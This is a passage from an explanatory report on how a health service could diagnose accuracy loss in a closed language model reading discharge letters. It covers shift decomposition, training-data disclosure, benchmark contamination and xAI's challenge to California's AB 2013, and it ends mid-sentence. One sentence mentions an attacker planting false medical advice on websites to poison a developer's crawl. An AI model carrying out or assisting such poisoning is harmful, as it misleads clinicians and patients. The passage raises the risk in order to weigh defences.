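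Using S also makes the estimate of changed answers more precise. With 1,000 checked letters on each side, the 4.0-point estimate has a standard error of about 1.7 points. Comparing error rates over the deployment mix instead would raise the standard error to about 3.1 points, because Portuguese would get 60% of the weight and the source has only 100 Portuguese letters.

S can be defined in other ways. If s(x) is proportional to the smaller of p(x) and q(x), the three parts become 2.5, 4.0 and 10.0 points. Cai and colleagues found that their conclusions didn't depend much on the definition, but they warn that the division between harder shared inputs and rare inputs is partly arbitrary.

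### Matching the remedy to the cause

Cai and colleagues tested the method on models that use US census data to predict whether a person has a job. In each test, they introduced a known flaw and checked whether the decomposition pointed to a remedy that worked.

| Flaw | Harder shared inputs | Changed answers | Rare inputs | Remedy | Accuracy in deployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No data on education, model moved from West Virginia to Maryland | 0.8 points | 6.3 points | 1.4 points | Add education | 61% to 70% |
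| Training data only on people aged 25 or under | 0.2 points | 0.0 points | 17.2 points | Collect data on all ages | 66% to 73% |
| Too many people aged 25 or under in the training data | 2.0 points | 0.3 points | 5.2 points | Reweight the existing data | 69% to 80% |

In the last case, rare inputs accounted for most of the drop in accuracy, but reweighting was enough because the training data included some older people. So even when rare inputs explain most of a drop, the developer may not need to collect new data.

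The health service can't reweight a closed model's training data, but it can send difficult letters to a pharmacist, rewrite the model's instructions, add worked examples to the prompt or, if the developer offers it, fine-tune the model on the service's own letters.

### Rare in the reference set or rare in training

Because the reference set stands in for the training data, the 9.1 points measure the effect of letters that are rare in that set, though they might have been common in training. The decomposition would be identical if half of the training data had been in Portuguese, so it can't show that the developer used little Portuguese. A service that misread the figure this way could easily pay to fine-tune the model on thousands of Portuguese letters. The model may already read Portuguese well and fail on local conventions, such as "SOS" for "take as needed", which one line in the instructions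 could explain.

The opposite mistake is also possible, because a reference set can't reveal unfamiliarity that was there from the start. If 60% of the reference letters had already been in Portuguese, with the same error rates, the overall error rate would have risen by only 4.0 points. That whole rise would count as changed answers, even if the model had never trained on a Portuguese clinical document.

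"Changed answers" likewise refers to answers that have changed since the service labelled its reference set. If the developer had fine-tuned the model to leave out "take as needed" painkillers and the service had always wanted them included, the resulting errors would already be counted in the 7.5%.

Training a model in several stages makes the confusion more likely. *Ask Your Distribution Shift if Pre-Training is Right for You* (2024) offers the rule of thumb that pretraining can help a model extrapolate to inputs missing from a later dataset, but doesn't correct failures caused by biases in that dataset. So a kind of letter could cause no trouble even if it were missing from both the fine-tuning data and the reference set. But if every fine-tuning example listed current medicines before stopped ones, the model might rely on that order however much Portuguese its pretraining data contained.

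The service could compare remedies by running the same 400 Portuguese letters with known answers first with the current instructions, then with an explanation of local abbreviations, and finally with a few worked examples from other letters. If the explanation removes most of the errors, the service doesn't need to pay for fine-tuning. The trial would still not show what the training data contained, because worked examples can also help a model trained on plenty of similar text.

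If the reference set has no Portuguese letters, the decomposition can't separate the causes for that language. S would contain only English letters. The error would rise from 5% to 24%, with 4 points counted as changed answers and the other 15 as rare inputs. Those 15 points would include any effect of the painkiller rule on Portuguese letters. Chen and Xia (2026), in *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts*, prove that the usual measure of changed answers has no definite value when some inputs occur on only one side. They instead pair source inputs with nearby deployment inputs and compare the answers within each pair. This always gives a number, but if the closest match for a Portuguese letter is an English letter about another patient, their medication lists may differ for reasons unrelated to any rule change.

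### What "changed answers" can include

The decomposition also depends on how the analyst describes the inputs. If language is the only feature, the 4.0 points cover everything that raised the error rate within a language, which could include a new painkiller rule, messier letters or an update to the model. The service can check for an update by rerunning the model on old letters. It can also ask the pharmacists to relabel some of those letters under today's rules. If the new lists match the old ones, the rules are probably not the cause.

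If a description of the inputs hides a difference between the old and new data, the accuracy lost to that difference is counted as loss from changed answers. Cai and colleagues saw this with a model that classifies land use in satellite images. A training method called DANN made the model's internal representations of old and new images hard to tell apart. The loss from differences in the inputs fell from 7.4 points to 1.7, but the loss from changed answers rose from about zero to 5.3, so the total barely improved. The service would have the same problem if it described its letters with multilingual embeddings that place translations close together. If the embeddings hid the difference in language completely, all 16.5 points would be counted as loss from changed answers.

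Some of the effect of a new rule can also be counted as an effect of rare inputs. Suppose the rule changed only at the Portuguese-speaking hospitals and raised their error rate by 8 points, while the English rate stayed at 5%. This would add 4.8 points to the overall error. Because Portuguese makes up only 23.6% of S, 1.9 of those points would count as changed answers and the other 2.9 as rare inputs.

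### Facts that the text does not show

Even a complete description of a letter can leave out something that determines the right answer. Suppose two hospitals both write "amoxicillin 500 mg". One means that the patient continues the course at home, and the other means that the course is over. If the second hospital starts sending more letters, the right answer for this wording appears to change, although neither hospital has changed its practice.

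Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael (2026), in *Omitted Variable Bias in Language Models Under Distribution Shift*, study this problem. The missing fact may lie outside the text, as with the hospital's convention, or a person may be able to read it in the text while the model's numerical representation has lost it. In both cases, the usual correction with density ratios can make the expected accuracy too high. Lin and colleagues give a limit on the error this causes:

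error in the estimate ≤ k · σ · ν

The analyst can calculate both σ and ν from the data. The value of σ is larger when errors vary more among inputs that look alike to the analyst, and ν is larger when the density ratios are larger. The strength of the omitted facts, k, is the product of three quantities: how much those facts would help predict errors, how much they would change the density ratios, and how closely these two effects are related.

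For the letters, with language as the only feature, σ is about 0.25 and ν about 1.94. Reweighting the source errors predicts that 20% of lists will be wrong in deployment, but the true figure is 24%. Omitted facts could explain this gap only if k were at least 0.08. The service can judge whether that is plausible by hiding a feature it knows, such as the medical specialty, and calculating k for that feature. The limit assumes that every situation in deployment also occurred in the source, which can be true of a hospital's long-standing convention but not of a rule introduced last month.

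Lin and colleagues tested GPT-4.1 on MATH, a set of competition problems, and on two altered versions of it. One version changed surface details such as the numbers, and the other changed the logic of the problems. The usual correction overestimated performance on both, and did so by more when the logic had changed. They expected GPT-4.1 to have seen the original problems in training but not the altered ones. They couldn't confirm this without OpenAI's training data, so it is unclear how much of the drop in accuracy came from harder logic and how much from the model having memorised answers.

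### How often changed answers are the main cause

In tabular data, changed answers are often the main cause of large losses. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, applied Cai and colleagues' decomposition to US census and traffic data. They examined 169 pairs of source and deployment data in which accuracy fell by more than 8 points. Changed answers accounted for more than half of the loss in 87% of the pairs. The table gives some individual results, including one with a smaller loss.

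| What the model predicts | Source and deployment | Fall in accuracy | Share due to changed answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether a taxi ride takes over 30 minutes | New York to Bogotá | 16.1 points | 100% |
| Whether income exceeds $50,000 | California to Puerto Rico | 10.3 points | 89% |
| Whether a person has public health insurance | Nebraska to Louisiana | 16.5 points | 62% |
| Whether a traffic accident is severe | California to Oregon | 21.6 points | 60% |
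| Whether a person has public health insurance | New York, 2010 to 2017 | 6.4 points | 13% |

Liu and colleagues suspect that missing information explains much of the fall in accuracy. The income data did not record how well people spoke English, which probably matters more for pay in California than in Puerto Rico. When they added this feature, the fall shrank from 10.3 points to 2.1. It made no significant difference for a model moved from California to South Dakota.

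These percentages don't apply to discharge letters. Liu and colleagues expect strong changes of this kind to be less common in language and images, where the input usually contains most of what is needed to find the answer. A letter normally names the patient's medicines, but it doesn't state the service's rule on painkillers, so the service should still check for changed answers.

Estimating accuracy from agreement between models relies on a close relationship between accuracy on old and new data, and the results also show that this relationship is not always close. Across 22 algorithms with many settings each, accuracy on the old data explained 75% of the variation in accuracy on the new data for New York's insurance data, where changed answers played a small part. It explained only 19% for the move from California to Puerto Rico.

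### Faulty data and affected subgroups

A fault in the software that prepares the data can look like either kind of shift. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a music service that predicts which customers will cancel. If the software fails to match some customers to their listening records, it enters zero activity for them. They appear to have lost interest, but they are no more likely to cancel than before.

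Leest and colleagues simulated this fault and tried to estimate the model's score on a scale from 0 to 1. Reweighting by density ratios gave an average error of 0.16, worse than the 0.09 from assuming that nothing had changed. The same method's error was only 0.01 when customers really had become less active. A converter that drops the second page of a PDF discharge letter would cause similar confusion, because the pharmacists, reading the original, would list medicines that the model never received. New instructions wouldn't help, so the service should compare the text it sends to the model with the original documents before it changes anything else.

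In *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025), Singh, Xia and colleagues found a real fault of this type while studying a model that predicts which patients will have an unplanned return to hospital. The model's accuracy fell by 6.1% when they moved it from an academic hospital to one serving mainly disadvantaged patients, and by 15.4% in a subgroup that made up 42% of the second hospital's patients. Their tests pointed to the number of emergency visits as a cause of both changed inputs and changed answers. The two hospitals extracted this number differently. After the researchers corrected the discrepancy, changes in the inputs no longer caused a significant loss of accuracy in any subgroup.

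The subgroup result also shows why an average is a poor guide to what needs correcting. The 4.0 points of changed answers for the discharge letters could come entirely from the 10% of letters that mention a "take as needed" painkiller, if the error rate on those letters rose by 40 points. Singh and colleagues also studied a model that predicts insurance coverage, and compared retraining it for everyone with an update limited to the affected subgroup and the variables involved. The limited update scored slightly higher overall (74.8 against 73.0, where guessing scores 50), and retraining for everyone made predictions worse for some people for whom the original model had worked well. After adding the painkiller rule to its instructions, the service should therefore also rerun letters that mention no such painkillers, to check that the new wording hasn't introduced errors there.

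## What a disclosure must contain to support diagnosis

The health service can measure how often the model misreads Portuguese letters, but it can't tell from the errors alone whether such letters were rare in training. If the developer offered to publish more than the law requires and asked what would help, the service could list the facts about the training data that each test needs.

| Item to publish | What it makes possible | Main cost to the developer |
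|---|---|---|
| Mixture weights for each training stage, by source, language and subject | Density ratios, and carrying a published score over to a different mix of letters | Competitors learn the recipe |
| Histogram of document dates | Finding medicines and advice that the data probably lack or describe out of date | Dating pages that carry no date |
| Filtering and deduplication rules | Recognising kinds of document that the developer removed | Competitors learn the methods |
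| Number of passes over each source | Converting counts in the data into how often the model saw something | Very little |
| Random sample from each stage | Two-sample tests, and density ratios for features missing from the tables | Removing personal and licensed text |
| Searchable index | Counting rare names, and tracing the model's wording | Servers, and exposure of copyrighted and personal text |
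| Train-test overlap | A baseline free of memorised test examples | Computing time, and possibly lower scores |
| Origins of synthetic data, and tasks and scoring rules for reinforcement learning | Finding narrow formats, and rules that differ from the deployer's | Competitors can reuse the tasks |

Developers already have several of these facts. The Olmo team, for example, chose its pretraining mix by training many small models on different mixes and using their scores to predict which mix would do best. A developer that works this way knows its exact mixture weights and can publish them with almost no effort.

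*The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) identifies the least a developer would have to reveal to meet each aim of disclosure. A description of sources is enough to show that the developer collected data from varied places. To judge whether the data represent a particular group, an auditor needs the whole dataset or a sufficiently large random sample. Shen and colleagues also note that a developer can give some examples extra weight through the training algorithm, which no transparency rule covers. The published data weights should include any such adjustment, or density ratios calculated from them will be wrong.

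### Shares, dates and rules

For each stage of training, the service needs a table that breaks down the data by language and document type together. Separate tables would not show how many of the clinical letters are in Portuguese. If 3% of the training data is in Portuguese and 0.1% consists of clinical letters, all of the letters could be in Portuguese, or none of them.

Developers could allow any such combination by describing every item instead of publishing it. *MILD*, a proposal sent to the US standards agency NIST, would have developers share a few properties of each training item. If those properties included language, document type and training stage, the service could count the Portuguese discharge letters in the fine-tuning data without reading them.

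Earlier documentation schemes describe composition one dataset at a time. The Virginia General Assembly's *AI Training DataBrief* summarises two of them. Datasheets for datasets cover a dataset's composition, purpose, collection, processing and upkeep. Data statements, designed for language data, also record the language variety, which would distinguish European from Brazilian Portuguese. *Transparency-First Medical Language Models* (Imanov, Yilmaz and colleagues, 2026) proposes a datasheet for clinical text with mandatory fields for sources, time span, language and type of note. With a completed datasheet for the fine-tuning data, the service could check whether that data included discharge letters.

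A developer that combined fifty well-documented datasets would still have to say how much of each it used and at which stage. Hugging Face's *Policy Questions Blog 1* proposes a minimum standard in which developers state which sources went into which development dataset. This would separate pretraining data from fine-tuning data, but it would not give each source's share of the data.

A disclosure needs a histogram of document dates because sources end at different times. *Olmo 3* gives a cutoff for each source. The Wikipedia text ends in March 2023, a collection of scientific papers in April 2023, the mathematical web pages in September 2024 and the general web pages in December 2024. A crawl of scientific and educational sites, added in mid-training, runs to June 2025. Reporting only the latest date, June 2025, would be correct but wouldn't show that the Wikipedia text ends more than two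 years earlier. Where the team found near-identical web pages, it kept the one with the latest crawl date, so old text may carry a recent date.

A deployer can learn what the training data lacks from a one-sentence filtering rule. The Olmo team kept only web pages that contained English text, so a deployer of Olmo 3 knows that Portuguese is nearly absent from its web data and that the team excluded it deliberately. Deduplication rules matter for documents that share a template. The team also removed repeated web passages of 500 bytes or more, keeping at least one copy of each. If a developer treated hospital letters this way, a template's standard paragraphs might remain in only one letter, however many the hospital had contributed.

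How often a model saw a term in training depends on how many times each page was repeated. When the Olmo team sampled its web pages, it discarded the lowest-rated ones and repeated the highest-rated ones up to seven times. A medicine mentioned 100 times in the collected pages could therefore have appeared anywhere from zero to 700 times in training. Exposure can also differ between models in one family. According to *OLMo-Detect* (2026), the two smallest OLMo 2 models went through their pretraining mix once, while the largest went through it one and a half times.

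### How far a random sample goes

Suppose the developer publishes 10,000 documents drawn at random from its training data, and none is a Portuguese discharge letter. If such letters make up a share s of the data, the chance that a random sample of n documents contains none is (1 − s)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% gives a 95% upper bound on s of about 3/n, or 0.03% for 10,000 documents.

That bound still allows 3 million letters in a corpus of 10 billion documents. The Olmo team drew its pretraining mix from a pool of about that size (9.97 billion documents). At 400 tokens each, the letters would total 1.2 billion tokens. The team tested a synthetic set of mathematics problems of similar size, 1.14 billion tokens, by continuing a model's training on equal parts of the problems and web text. The model's score on the MATH competition problems rose by 13.2 points. The same amount of text spread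 thinly through pretraining would probably have less effect, but the empty sample does not rule out useful exposure to discharge letters. To lower the bound to 3,000 letters, the developer would have to publish 10 million documents.

The same sample gives quite precise estimates for common features. If 300 of the 10,000 documents are in Portuguese, the estimated share of Portuguese is 3%, with a 95% interval of about 2.7% to 3.3%. With 60% of the service's letters in Portuguese, the density ratio is 20, and its interval is 18 to 22.5.

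Sampling each training stage separately provides much more information about rare documents, because the later stages are small. The table applies the 0.03% bound to the training data for the largest OLMo 2 model.

| Training stage | Documents | Letters that an empty sample of 10,000 still allows |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 3,081 million | 920,000 |
| Mid-training (new sources only) | 81 million | 24,000 |
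| Post-training | 1.7 million | 510 |

Examples of medication extraction would most likely be in post-training, where the bound is tightest. The developer could also sample one subject more heavily. If 1% of a 10-billion-document corpus is medical, a sample of 10,000 medical documents with no Portuguese discharge letters would limit the total number of such letters to 30,000.

A developer that discloses a sample of its training data has to say whether it sampled documents or tokens. Academic PDFs supplied 13.6% of the tokens in Olmo 3's pretraining mix but only about 2% of the documents, because they average 9,600 tokens each, compared with 1,400 for the web pages. Someone who estimated the makeup of the text from a random sample of documents would underestimate the PDFs' share by a factor of about six. The sample should also come from the data as the model received it, after filtering and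 repetition.

### What open data have made possible

The developers of a few models have published the training data itself, so outsiders don't need these partial disclosures. The Allen Institute for AI released the training mixes for every stage of Olmo 3, the larger pools they were drawn from, the processing code and intermediate versions of the model. It also released a 150-billion-token version of the pretraining mix for people with less computing power. *Apertus* (2025) describes fully open models of up to 70 billion parameters, trained on 15 trillion tokens in 1,811 languages. The health service would learn more from the Apertus data than from Olmo 3's because it could measure how much of the text is in Portuguese. Hugging Face published the classifiers it had built for its SmolLM models to rate the educational value of code, and the Olmo team used them to select code.

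The most direct use of open data is to look up a model's own words. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that searches the 4.6 trillion training tokens behind an OLMo model for passages from the model's answer. From each position in the answer, the tool looks for the longest run of tokens that also occurs in the data. One lookup in a sorted infini-gram index finds where the rest of the answer would belong, and one of the two neighbouring entries shares the longest opening with that text. The tool keeps the longest and most unusual matches, retrieves up to ten documents for each and ranks the documents by relevance. The search takes 4.5 seconds on average for an answer of about 460 tokens.

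Liu and colleagues give three examples. A statement that the Space Needle was built for the 1962 World's Fair matched web pages a reader could check. A phrase in a Tolkien-style story matched fan fiction about hobbits. In a correct answer to a competition problem, a calculation matched the post-training data word for word, so the model may have recalled that step instead of working it out.

The service could use such a tool to investigate its errors. Suppose a letter prescribes 850 mg of metformin and the model writes "metformin 500 mg twice daily". If that phrase is common in the training data and the 850 mg version is rare, the model may have reproduced the common phrase instead of the prescribed dose. Liu and colleagues warn that a match does not show that a document caused the output. The service would have to test this explanation, for instance by checking whether the model also replaces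 unusual doses of other medicines with common ones.

A missing match is also weak evidence. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on programs with renamed variables. For passages longer than 15 tokens, it scored 30 to 45 points lower than another method on a measure of how highly the true source ranked. Each renamed variable broke the match, leaving short fragments that many documents shared. Names and dates that differ between patients would break up matches in discharge letters in the same way.

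Open models also let researchers test methods intended for closed ones. *The Illusion of Reasoning* (2026) presents a method for detecting whether a model was trained on test questions, and tries it on two OLMo models that, according to their developers, were trained on part of MATH. All four of the method's measures flagged Olmo 3 with high confidence, but only two did so for OLMo 2. Without a published training record, nobody could have known that the other two measures should have given a stronger signal.

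### What publication costs

Some of the burdens of disclosure are practical. OLMoTrace runs on a server with 64 virtual processors and 40 terabytes of fast storage. The Apertus team dropped pages from sites that had opted out of AI crawling by January 2025, including pages crawled before the sites opted out. The Olmo team could not use some strong synthetic datasets because a model with a restrictive licence had written them, so the team generated its own versions. The replacement for a mathematics dataset worked at least as well as the original in the team's trials, but the replacement for a coding dataset raised a programming score by 5 points, compared with 10.3 for the original.

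Publication also exposes whatever the data contain, including copyrighted and personal text. Tech Policy Press' *How Big AI Developers Are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* attributes developers' growing secrecy partly to a wish to avoid liability. But exposure can benefit the public. Whitmer and Rashkovich (2026), in *What Data Was Your AI Trained On?*, point out that outside researchers found child sexual abuse material in a widely used image dataset only because they could inspect it.

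Developers who release their training data also risk their reputation. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues, 2026) reports that at least 49.5% of the questions from ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles, were in Olmo 3's reinforcement learning data. The Olmo team had reported a score on that test, and has since fixed the error. Spiesberger and colleagues warn against concluding that Olmo 3 is worse than other models in this respect, because nobody can run the same search on a closed model's data. Fewer developers will allow such searches if readers penalise those who do.

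### Train-test overlap and the baseline

Overlap matters for diagnosing shift because it raises the score against which the deployer judges its own results. Suppose the developer reports 94% accuracy on a public collection of clinical letters. It trained on 40% of them, and the model gets all of those right but only 90% of the others:

0.40 × 100% + 0.60 × 90% = 94%.

The model then gets 80% of the health service's lists right. The service looks for a shift large enough to explain a loss of 14 points, but 4 of those points come from the overlap. If the developer gave separate scores for the letters it had trained on and the letters it had not, the service could measure its loss from 90%.

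*Language model developers should report train-test overlap* (Zhang, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) argues that anyone who publishes results on a public test should also publish either the training data or statistics on its overlap with the test, much as statisticians publish confidence intervals. The developer chooses which tests to report, and usually nobody else can search its data. The alternatives to disclosure all have weaknesses. Estimates of overlap from a model's behaviour are unreliable, secret tests require trust in whoever holds them, and new tests may no longer be unseen once developers train on later data. Some test authors insert a unique marker so that developers can filter the test out of their training data, but people often copy the questions without the marker.

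Zhang and colleagues give the example of GPT-4. OpenAI reported the model's result on programming problems from the website Codeforces and said there was no contamination. Others then found that the model solved ten out of ten problems from before 2021 and none of the more recent ones.

Zhang and colleagues examined the main model from each of 30 developers, all with results published before September 2024, and nine met their standard. Four of the nine had open training data (Pythia, OLMo, RedPajama-INCITE and StarCoder 2), and the other five came with a published analysis or a description of how the developer had filtered out test questions (GPT-4, Llama 3.1, Qwen2, Writer's Palmyra X V3 and Apple's models). The team obtained new information about three of the remaining 21 by contacting their developers.

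No newer count uses the same method. The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index gave none of its 13 companies, including OpenAI, Meta, Alibaba and Writer, credit for disclosing overlap between training and test data. The index applied its own criteria, so this does not prove that those four companies had stopped reporting it. Anthropic had published no overlap analysis for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but its description of how it removed test questions from Claude Opus 4.5's training data was detailed enough for Spiesberger and colleagues to reproduce the method. Outsiders can measure overlap directly for the newer open models Olmo 3 and Apertus.

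The developer should publish its rule for matching test data against training data, with some example matches, and cover every stage of training. A single overlap percentage would not be enough, because most developers look for runs of words that occur in both, and some of these are only stock phrases. For example, a match on "take one tablet twice a day" does not mean that the model trained on a test letter.

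A disclosure should also report the measured effect of leaked test material on scores, since leakage does not always raise them. The Olmo team ran mid-training twice, with and without the test material it had found in its data. Scores on some reading and mathematics tests were substantially higher with the leaked material. But on GSM8K, which had leaked completely, the model did better without it, apparently because the leaked copies were formatted differently from the test.

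Word matching also misses reworded questions. Spiesberger and colleagues searched all of Olmo 3's post-training data and 1% of its pretraining data for examples that would teach a model to solve a test question despite different wording. They used embeddings to find candidates and a language model to judge them. They found at least one such example for every problem in MBPP, a test of basic programming, and for 76% of the Codeforces problems. Published methods for removing test questions, all applied together, would have caught 11% of the Codeforces matches and under 1% of the MBPP matches.

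Training on reworded test questions can also raise scores on questions from the same test that the model has never seen in any form. Spiesberger and colleagues fine-tuned three models on 10,000 examples, of which 500 were reworded versions of half the questions in MuSR, a reasoning test. On the other half, these models scored 10 to 11 points higher than models fine-tuned only on clean data. (For Olmo 3, part of the gap arose because the model fine-tuned on clean data got worse during training.) In the clinical letters example, the 90% on unseen letters could therefore still be too high if the developer had trained on paraphrases of the other letters. Spiesberger and colleagues recommend reporting results on a second test from the same field, since a gain on only one suggests that the model has learned that test more than the skill.

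A developer can afford to search for reworded questions. Embedding the 260 gigabytes of Olmo 3 text took about two days on eight H100 processors, or roughly $770 at the Olmo team's own figure of $2 per processor-hour. At that rate, embedding the whole pretraining mix would cost less than $80,000, which is under 3% of the $2.75 million the team estimates for training its 32-billion-parameter model. Judging the candidates would cost extra.

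### The decisions behind the data

*What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide* (Orr, 2026) objects that a list of contents shows what is in a dataset but not why. For example, companies do not disclose how their web crawlers choose pages, and these choices can favour older, well-linked, English-language sites run by institutions. *The social construction of datasets* (Orr and Crawford, 2024) draws on interviews with dataset creators and describes their work as messy. Orr argues that documentation written afterwards turns this work into a tidy story and hides the points where someone could have decided differently.

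The objection matters little for a density ratio, which depends on how much Portuguese the model received, not why. The developer's reasons become useful when the published figures don't cover the material a deployer is working with. The Olmo team chose its mix to do well on a particular set of tests, and the best mix changed when the team emphasised mathematics, code or question answering in those tests. A deployer who knows this can expect the mix to favour material that helps with the chosen tests, even if no table mentions hospital letters. The developer should therefore add a sentence or two to its filtering rules about what it was trying to improve.

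### Synthetic data and reinforcement learning

A description of documents is somewhat less informative for the later stages of training, because models now learn so much from generated text and from their own attempts at tasks. About 58% of the tokens in Olmo 3's mid-training mix came from sources that the team labelled synthetic, whereas no source in its pretraining mix had that label. Developers can still describe these later stages usefully if they explain how the examples were produced.

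For synthetic data, the useful facts are the generating model, its instructions, the source texts and the number of examples made from each text. The Olmo team reports, for instance, that it generated 100 new problems from each of the 7,500 training problems in MATH. Readers who know this will be cautious about treating the model's MATH score as a measure of general mathematical ability, but they couldn't learn it from a disclosure that listed the data only as "mathematics".

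The exact format of the training examples also matters. When the Olmo team left the special markers for chat turns in its mid-training data, the model printed them in its answers. Its GSM8K score fell from 49% to zero, mainly because the scoring program could no longer read the answers. The score was 46% when ordinary text replaced the markers. A deployer who saw a few raw examples could immediately recognise the cause of such a failure.

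For reinforcement learning, the developer could publish the number of tasks by type and language, the software environment, the rule that decided whether an attempt succeeded, and a sample of scored attempts. The sample should come from several points in training because the attempts change as the model improves. The Allen Institute released its reinforcement learning data, code and intermediate versions of its models, so outsiders can also generate new attempts.

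The scoring rule may be the most useful of these facts for the health service, because it determines what the model learned to treat as a right answer. Suppose the developer trained the model to extract medication lists, and the checker marked every "take as needed" painkiller as an error. The service could learn this from the scoring rule, but not from counts of letters by language or date, and could correct for it in its instructions before the pharmacists checked any lists.

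## Getting answers about training data that stay private

Developers will often refuse a health service that asks for mixture weights or a searchable index, and they may have good reasons not to publish their data or training recipe. But the service mostly needs answers to narrow questions, such as how much of the clinical text was in Portuguese, and there are ways to answer them while keeping the corpus private.

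### Why developers withhold the data

xAI's *Plaintiff X.AI LLC's Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026), a filing in its lawsuit over California's AB 2013, sets out the commercial argument. xAI claims trade secrets in the sources of its datasets, their sizes and the methods it uses to clean them. If a developer of legal AI finds useful documents in a place its competitors have overlooked, naming the source lets them collect the same documents. xAI adds that its choice of mixture would be extremely valuable to competitors, and that consumers care more about a model's performance than about technical details of its data.

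Other developers have disclosed a good deal about their training data and kept operating. IBM received full marks for data in the 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index, and the Allen Institute for AI publishes its full training recipe. Neither is an ideal comparison with xAI, because IBM sells mainly to businesses and the Allen Institute is a non-profit. OpenAI and Anthropic compete with xAI directly, and *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)* (Sokhansanj, 2026) points out that both have posted summaries under the same law. Those summaries are general, so they show only that a general summary does little harm. The trade-secret argument is stronger against publishing mixture weights, which are needed to calculate a density ratio. The argument about consumers is weaker, since a performance score may not hold for the health service's own mix of letters.

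Developers also risk copyright claims, because rights holders can use a list of sources to work out whom to sue. The risk is real for a searchable index but small for a summary. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) explains that an illustrator might learn a dataset's source and collection period from a California summary, but could not look up a particular drawing. A count of Portuguese clinical documents would reveal even less. Secrecy towards the public also does not keep the data from a claimant who has already sued. As evidence that training data are confidential, xAI cites a protective order in a lawsuit that authors brought against OpenAI. Such orders let the other side examine evidence while limiting who may see it and what they may do with it.

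Protecting personal data is a strong reason not to publish training documents, especially if they include patients' letters. But keeping the corpus private doesn't fully protect those patients. *Mitigating Downstream Model Risks via Model Provenance* (Wang, Iranzad and colleagues, 2024) notes that models tend to memorise training data, which raises privacy concerns even when people can reach a model only through a public interface. Totals are much safer to release than documents, although a very small total can still identify someone.

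A list of sources could also help an attacker, who might plant false medical advice on a website before the developer's next crawl. Publishing the list after training reduces this risk, but the next model may draw on the same sites. But openness also helps people find data that are already bad. The same 2024 study traced at least four published healthcare models to PLIP, a pathology model whose training data may have included illegal images. The search took more than 60 hours and depended on documents that named the earlier model and its data. The Center for AI and Digital Policy's *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* (2026) adds that removing certain data is probably the best safeguard against misuse for chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, and that outsiders can't confirm the removal without transparency. None of this evidence measures how much a source list would help an attacker.

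### xAI's challenge to the California law

xAI sued California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, on 29 December 2025, three days before AB 2013 took effect. The next day it posted a short summary that, it said, revealed no trade secrets. It argued that requiring a fuller one would take its property without compensation and compel it to speak in violation of the First Amendment, and that the law was too vague to follow.

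On 4 March 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law while the case continued. According to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026), he accepted that datasets could be trade secrets but found that xAI had not identified its own. In its complaint, xAI conceded that many companies' datasets overlap and did not allege that its own were unique, unusually large or cleaned in a distinctive way. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) quotes his criticism of xAI's "generalizations and hypotheticals". A more specific claim could still succeed. Sokhansanj notes that the law covers models released as far back as 2022, before it existed, which could strengthen the argument that xAI had reason to expect confidentiality.

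The compelled-speech argument came closer to succeeding. xAI wanted the court to apply strict scrutiny, under which California would need a compelling interest and a law fitted tightly to it. Bernal decided that the summaries were probably commercial speech because they help people choose between products. He therefore applied an intermediate test, under which the law must directly advance a substantial interest without demanding more than necessary. He did not believe that information about training data was useless to every consumer, but he had too little evidence to decide whether the law demanded too much. PPC Land reports that he saw a "distinct possibility" of xAI winning on this point, but an injunction requires a likelihood. On the claim that the law was vague, he observed that xAI used the word "dataset" throughout its own complaint with apparent ease.

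xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit. Bonta replied that the law covers "classic commercial speech", in a brief summarised in MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026). Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) describes a supporting brief that argues for a more relaxed test whenever a law provides accurate information about a product. A group of AI researchers made a point that bears on diagnosis. As MLex's *AI researchers urge US appeals court to uphold California AI transparency Law* (2026) reports, they argued that undisclosed data can conceal benchmark contamination, the overlap that inflates test scores.

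Atkins (2026) reports in *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law* that the judges appeared sceptical of xAI's case at the hearing on 18 November 2026. The judges cited recent decisions that upheld disclosure laws on drug prices and climate change. But Popular AI reports that Judge Danielle Forrest also asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information ends. The court had published no decision by 28 November, and the law remains in force.

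Nine days before the hearing, the same court issued a climate ruling that suggests where a limit might lie. Mayer Brown's *U.S. Court Of Appeals For The Ninth Circuit Issues Ruling* (2026) explains that California may require companies to report emissions from their own operations, but that the judges blocked rules on supply-chain emissions and climate-related financial risk. By analogy, a developer's count of its own Portuguese documents looks like the permitted kind of disclosure, while an assessment of the risks those data create looks more like the blocked kind.

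Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* warns that a broad ruling for xAI could undermine other disclosure laws, such as California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. A ruling for California would not give the health service a density ratio, because AB 2013 does not require developers to disclose each language's share of the training data. A law that required this might avoid some of the trade-secret problem by having developers send the figures to a regulator instead of publishing them. Sokhansanj notes that SB 53 already lets developers redact trade secrets from what they publish.

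### Having the developer run the test

The service can negotiate for an answer to its own question instead of waiting for the courts. It has five broad options, some of which work better together.

| Method | What leaves the developer | Whom the service has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| The developer runs the service's test | One number | The developer |
| An auditor or regulator inspects the data | A conclusion | The inspector, and the developer to show the real data |
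| A secure enclave runs an agreed program | One number | The chip maker, and the developer to load the real data |
| Someone releases a count with random noise | An approximate total | Whoever does the counting |
| The developer proves which data it used | The data, code and weights, seen only by a verifier | The verifier |

With the first method, the service need not send any letters. For simple features, the developer can calculate maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) from averages alone. The service reports that 40% of its letters are in English and 60% in Portuguese. If the shares among clinical documents in the training data are 90% and 10%, then

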